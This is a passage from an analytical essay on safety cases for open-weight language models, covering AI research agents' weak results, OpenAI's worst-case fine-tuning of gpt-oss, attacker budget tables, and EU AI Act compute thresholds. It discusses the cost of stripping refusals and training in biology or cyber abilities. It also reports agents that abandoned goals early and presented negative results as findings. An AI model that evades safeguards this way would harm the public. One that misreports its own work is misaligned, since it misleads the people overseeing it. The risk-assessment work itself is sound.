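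The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who evaluated their two papers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. Their own automatic reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

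Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A publishable paper must also meet a much higher standard than a useful fine-tuned model. Companies report better results on their own work. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's July 2026 claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but they note that the claim is absent from the 81-page system card.

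Someone who already has a good grader and a separate test set needs little of the judgement that these agents lacked, because the agent can keep trying whatever raises the score, but someone who has to invent the tasks and the grader needs much more. The agents also tend to give up early. If a developer uses one to check an inability claim and it reports that training cannot teach the model some skill, the developer should find out how much of the budget the agent spent and whether it tried more than one approach.

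## Threat models for attackers with few resources

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want and what resources they have. An attacker who modifies a language model may want it to stop refusing requests, or to do something it can't yet do reliably. Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes few resources, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of such models to disable their safeguards. An inability argument already allows for the removal of refusals, so it is undermined only if an attacker can also make the model more capable.

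A higher test score may not show whether an attacker removed a model's refusals or taught it something new. A model that refuses every question scores zero, so removing its refusals raises its score without teaching it anything.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger of its two versions, which has about 120 billion parameters, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's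 internal training system.

The team mainly compared the tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It beat the human expert baseline at writing long answers to questions but fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had added training data for that skill.

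Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. The released model scored about zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer, so much of the improvement on that test came from no longer refusing.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests. On average, the tuned gpt-oss model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than an open-weight DeepSeek model with web browsing. The gap between gpt-oss and o3 was smaller than in OpenAI's own tests.

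For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises. Its score on a separate set of professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. The team also tested models on five simulated networks that require a sequence of steps. They expected a human professional to be able to complete all five, but no model, including o3, completed any without hints.

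The model failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, and its knowledge of cybersecurity had little to do with it. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on the agentic skills it lacked here. Browsing rarely helped. The tuned model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

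Other methods, including imitation of a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points. The team also estimated how far repeated attempts would go, by fitting a curve to the share of exercises that the model solves at least once in k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate in one attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but if α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. Based on this fit, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

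That estimate is an extrapolation, but it implies that the model could solve many more of these exercises than it usually did. Reinforcement learning on 264 tasks did little to help it solve them reliably, even with OpenAI's methods. A larger or more varied set of tasks might have worked better, and Wallace and colleagues list the small size and narrow coverage of their training data among the study's limitations.

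### Would a poorer attacker do worse?

OpenAI's inability to make gpt-oss dangerous with these resources is some evidence, but not proof, that an attacker with less money and skill would also fail. The assumed budget was generous. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, comparable to the total for the ScaleRL study, though on slower processors. Wallace and colleagues also note that preparing some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

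An attacker with less money than Wallace and colleagues assume might do almost as well. They give a budget for the attacker but don't report what their own runs cost. Most of the biology gain came from answering questions and searching the web, neither of which obviously needs a seven-figure budget. In cybersecurity, the extra training produced no clear gain, so an attacker who skipped it would have a model about as capable as the tuned one. The study shows that heavy spending added little to this model, but it didn't compare budgets, so it can't show how much protection comes from an attacker's lack of money.

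The gpt-oss result also isn't evidence that attackers would gain equally little from a model released after lighter training. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which presumably left less for an attacker to gain. DeepSeek's base model, which had none, had much more to gain.

This evidence also comes from one developer, OpenAI, testing a model it wanted to release. SecureBio contributed outside tests, but OpenAI did the tuning. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models in October 2025 and found that only gpt-oss came with tests of this kind. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't use unreported results in a safety argument.

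A single team also differs from a large population of attackers. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss's downloads at more than three million a month. Suppose that 100 people independently try to train a dangerous ability into a model and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for harmful use can publish the modified weights, and even the poorest attacker then only needs to download them. People have already shared open-weight models that they fine-tuned specifically for harmful uses. A safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to cover the most capable person who would share the result. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so they can't publish them.

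### Three kinds of attacker

The evidence on data, compute and skill is enough to roughly describe three attackers. Entries marked with an asterisk are assumptions, and the rest come from the prices, memory estimates and services in earlier sections.

| | Customer of a hosted service | Individual with rented processors | Funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A closed model that the provider agrees to train | An open-weight model with up to 70 billion parameters, using LoRA | Any open-weight model, including one with 671 billion parameters |
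| Graded tasks | Dozens to hundreds, which the provider screens | Hundreds written by hand*, or thousands if a program can write and grade them | Thousands, some written by experts* |
| Compute | $400 to $5,000 per job | $5,000 in total* | $1 million* |
| Skill | Can design tasks and a grader* | Can follow a published recipe or direct an AI agent* | Has experienced staff and a training system of its own* |
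| Main obstacle | Screening and loss of access | Long runs and hard grading | Hard grading |

The customer's lower figure is the cost of the job in OpenAI's billing example, and the upper figure is the cost at which Microsoft pauses a job, although the customer can choose to continue. The customer gets the strongest starting model of the three but needs the provider's cooperation throughout.

The individual's $5,000 buys 2,500 GPU-hours, enough for about 49 short runs on a model with 7 billion parameters or about five on one with 70 billion. This attacker can therefore make mistakes and try again. But the ProRL run took 16,000 GPU-hours, more than six times this budget. If adding a new ability usually takes a run that long, the individual can only make a model more reliable at things it sometimes gets right. They may still be able to add an ability if a program can generate and grade the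 task cheaply, as with Alam and Rastogi's scheduling puzzles.

The funded group could pay for about 31 training runs of ProRL's length. Writing the training tasks may cost the group as much as computing does. If each task takes an expert an hour to write at $100 an hour, 5,000 tasks cost $500,000, and someone still has to grade the model's answers. Spending more also does little to speed up a task whose result takes weeks to appear.

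An attacker's budget also limits how low the model's initial success rate can be for training to work. With right-or-wrong grading and a low success rate p, each group that gives a training signal takes about 1/p answers. If a run needs 100 such groups to get going (a guess), an attacker whose budget covers T answers can start from a success rate as low as about 100/T. The next table applies this to a model with 7 billion parameters, using the speeds estimated earlier for ordinary answers of 4,000 tokens and for an agent that configures servers.

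| Type of task | Answers per GPU-hour | Lowest starting rate for $5,000 | Lowest starting rate for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 1,000 | 0.004% (1 in 25,000) | 0.00002% (1 in 5 million) |
| Slow agent task | 33 | 0.12% (1 in 825) | 0.0006% (1 in 165,000) |

For written answers, even the individual can start with a model that looks completely incapable in an ordinary test. The slow agent task requires a success rate thirty times as high, so the time spent waiting for commands to run gives some protection that falling processor prices won't remove. These figures overstate the success rate needed by an attacker who starts with easier tasks, gives useful partial credit or finds the few tasks on which the model does best.

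### The lag of open-weight models

An attacker who lacks the resources to improve a model can wait for a better one to be released. Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, citing work from 2024 and 2025. The lag may have changed since then, and it differs between fields.

Still, if the lag is 6 to 12 months, open-weight models would reach the general level of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, between October 2025 and April 2026. The finding that tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 was useful for judging the release in August 2025, but it is little help in judging what an attacker could start from a year or more later.

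Because of the lag, an attacker can wait for a better model instead of training one. A ProRL-length run costs about $32,000 at the rate assumed here, while waiting a year costs nothing and gives the attacker a model that is better at most things. Training is still useful to attackers who are in a hurry, or when models improve more slowly at the attacker's task than they do in general. The poorest attackers therefore have the most reason to wait, and a limited training budget holds them back only until someone else releases a model with the ability they want.

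Wallace and colleagues defended the release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these scored about as well as untuned gpt-oss. They didn't fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. This strengthens their case that gpt-oss added little.

They also warn against only comparing a new model with the best one already available. If every developer accepts a model that is two points better than the best one available, ten releases in a row add 20 points, although no single step looks large. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit, and to set one they have to estimate what an attacker could train the model to do.

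### Cost as a premise in a safety case

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. An inability argument likewise holds only for attackers whose resources fall below some limit, and a safety case could state that limit openly.

Goemans and colleagues provide a natural place to put the cost. For each risk, their template names a type of attacker, a method of attack and a target. Developers begin with the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their main example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. A developer could add a limit on training to that claim:

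*A technical non-expert who spends up to $5,000 on processors and 200 hours on tasks and grading cannot train this model to give them the abilities of an apprentice.*

The developer then has to test the claim by training the model within those limits. One failed run would be weak evidence, so several teams should try, using recipes suited to short runs, and each should be free to use AI agents and any public data. Staged release could also involve outsiders. Casper and colleagues discuss letting people fine-tune a model through a hosted service before its weights become public. They point out that the developer usually wouldn't want to restrict the training data in this case, because the aim is to see realistic misuse while the developer can still change its plans.

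Sampling from the untrained model is a cheaper check. On the assumptions behind the last table, the individual attacker can start from a success rate as low as 100/T. To be 95% sure that the average rate is lower than that, an evaluator needs about 3T/100 failures and no successes, spread evenly over the proxy tasks. That is 3% of the T answers the attacker can afford, so the check would cost at most $150 for the individual's budget and $30,000 for the funded group's. A success would show that the model may be trainable within the budget. A long series of failures would rule out only the simplest attack, in which the attacker trains directly on the final task, so sampling can't replace the training runs.

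The next step is to compare the trained models with a threshold. Goemans and colleagues suggest finding the threshold by giving the same tasks to people with different levels of skill. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the tasks and the best trained model, tested on 300, solves 20%. The margin of error on the model's score is about 4.5 percentage points, so the model is clearly below the apprentices on these tasks, though the gap might be smaller on real ones.

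A safety margin can also take the form of money. The developer could claim protection against a $5,000 attack but run the test with $50,000. If the cost of reaching a given result halves every h months, a test at M times the claimed budget remains valid for

h × log₂(M) months

With M = 10, this gives a period of 20 months if costs halve every six months and 10 months if they halve every three, though both rates are illustrative. Cheaper processors, better algorithms and better training agents would all shorten the period. A sudden improvement, such as a stronger open-weight model that can act as a teacher, could end it early.

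The developer should therefore set a date for repeating the tests and name events that would bring it forward. Goemans and colleagues call for a written procedure for revising a safety case when circumstances change. They also suggest that evaluators watch public leaderboards for new ways of getting better performance from similar models. With open weights, a bad result can only inform later releases and warn defenders, so the original margin has to last until attackers can download a better model.

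The gpt-oss study covers part of this procedure. Wallace and colleagues described the attacker's resources, trained the model and compared it with o3, which was below the "High" danger level. They didn't test what smaller or larger budgets would achieve or set a date for repeating the work. SecureBio's results suggest that the tuned model was no less capable than o3.

Each step in an inability argument adds some doubt. Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats every claim as either true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities instead. If an argument needs five independent claims and a developer is 90% sure of each, the developer should be only 59% sure of the conclusion. A precise budget makes an inability argument easier to test, but the argument can still fail if the proxy tasks were badly chosen or the attacker has better data than assumed.

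### The European threshold for modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat someone who modifies such a model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for such a change is whether the modification used more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines aren't binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

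Reinforcement fine-tuning rarely comes near this threshold. An annex to the guidelines estimates that training a language model with 1.54 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10^23 operations, one-third of which is 5.5 × 10^22. The model in the sail experiment was about the same size, so the annex's figure can serve as an estimate of the compute used in its original training.

| Run | Operations | Share of original training |
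|---|---|---|
| Sail problem, full run | 3 × 10^19 (estimate) | 0.02% |
| ProRL | 4.5 × 10^21 (if it used A100s at the speed assumed earlier) | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Not calculated | 3.75% of pretraining |
| Threshold for the 1.54-billion-parameter model | 5.5 × 10^22 | 33% |

The sail run would have to be about 1,800 times as large to reach the threshold. At the same speed and rental price, training even this very small model would then take nearly 200,000 GPU-hours and cost about $400,000. Even DeepSeek's run, which greatly changed its model's reasoning, used only about one-ninth of the required share.

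If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, a legal category for the most capable models, and one-third of 10^23 for any other. The funded group's $1 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, which is four times the lower threshold but 4% of the higher one. The rule could therefore cover a run of this size on an ordinary model but miss the same run on a model with systemic risk.

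The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its compute threshold, and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking. It reasons that someone who uses this much compute will probably change the model significantly and will have used a lot of new data. That is reasonable, but a modification that uses too little compute to meet the threshold can also change a model significantly, as DeepSeek's run shows.

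The rule was not meant to catch attackers, who are unlikely to document their work voluntarily. Its duties also apply to providers who place a model on the EU market, so they don't cover someone who trains a model for private use. The rule matters to inability arguments mainly because it leaves the original developer responsible for small modifications. The Commission justifies the new provider's safety duties partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how large modifications will change the risk, which implies that developers can be expected to foresee at least some effects of smaller ones. A developer of a model with systemic risk must assess its risks throughout the model's life, and it seems obvious that this assessment should include cheap reinforcement fine-tuning.

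### Do the barriers still protect?

Wallace and colleagues give the best evidence that these requirements limit attackers with few resources. A capable team with OpenAI's training system failed to improve gpt-oss much at cybersecurity, and the model still couldn't complete a simulated attack without hints. They conclude that releasing the model added only a small risk. The same work is harder for an amateur because useful runs are long, grading is difficult, and noticing a bad result takes experience.

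Casper and colleagues are more doubtful. They write that an attack with thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether obtaining the training data is a serious obstacle. They also report that defences against fine-tuning tend to do worse in independent tests. Developers often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but testers have broken the best defences within several hundred steps.

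The low price in their argument doesn't apply directly to reinforcement fine-tuning. Most of the attacks they discuss restore behaviour that a developer had tried to suppress, and supervised fine-tuning costs much less per step. At the rates used above, 3,000 steps of reinforcement fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $3,000. An individual could still afford that, so the difference in price matters less than whether the training would achieve anything.

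Attackers will find it harder to teach a model knowledge it lacks than to restore behaviour it was trained to suppress. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed material on a whole scientific field from the pretraining data, and the resulting models resisted thousands of steps of later fine-tuning. One filter used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Reinforcement fine-tuning is especially bad at teaching missing knowledge because grades carry so little information.

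An attacker can get around data filtering by supplying the missing texts when using the model. In one experiment, a filtered model could still answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a suitable source. Web browsing can also supply such texts, and it was one of the two main reasons for gpt-oss's improvement in biology. OpenAI's filtering was milder than in that experiment. It roughly halved the amount of some biology data and had little visible effect on the model's scores.

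The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. In cybersecurity exercises, a program can grade thousands of attempts, so the need for data is a minor barrier. The main obstacle for gpt-oss was that it was generally weak as an agent, and better open-weight models are likely to reduce that problem without any effort from the attacker. In laboratory work, a written answer can sound right and still fail in practice, and checking it takes experts or experiments. Cheap processors don't remove that barrier, and even a funded group would need a long time to overcome it.

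For an attacker with few resources, the price of compute is the weakest of the three barriers, and a shortage of reliable grading is probably the strongest. Developers could measure how much compute costs and poor grading each limit such attackers by training the same open-weight model with budgets of $5,000, $50,000 and $1 million, and with graders of different quality.
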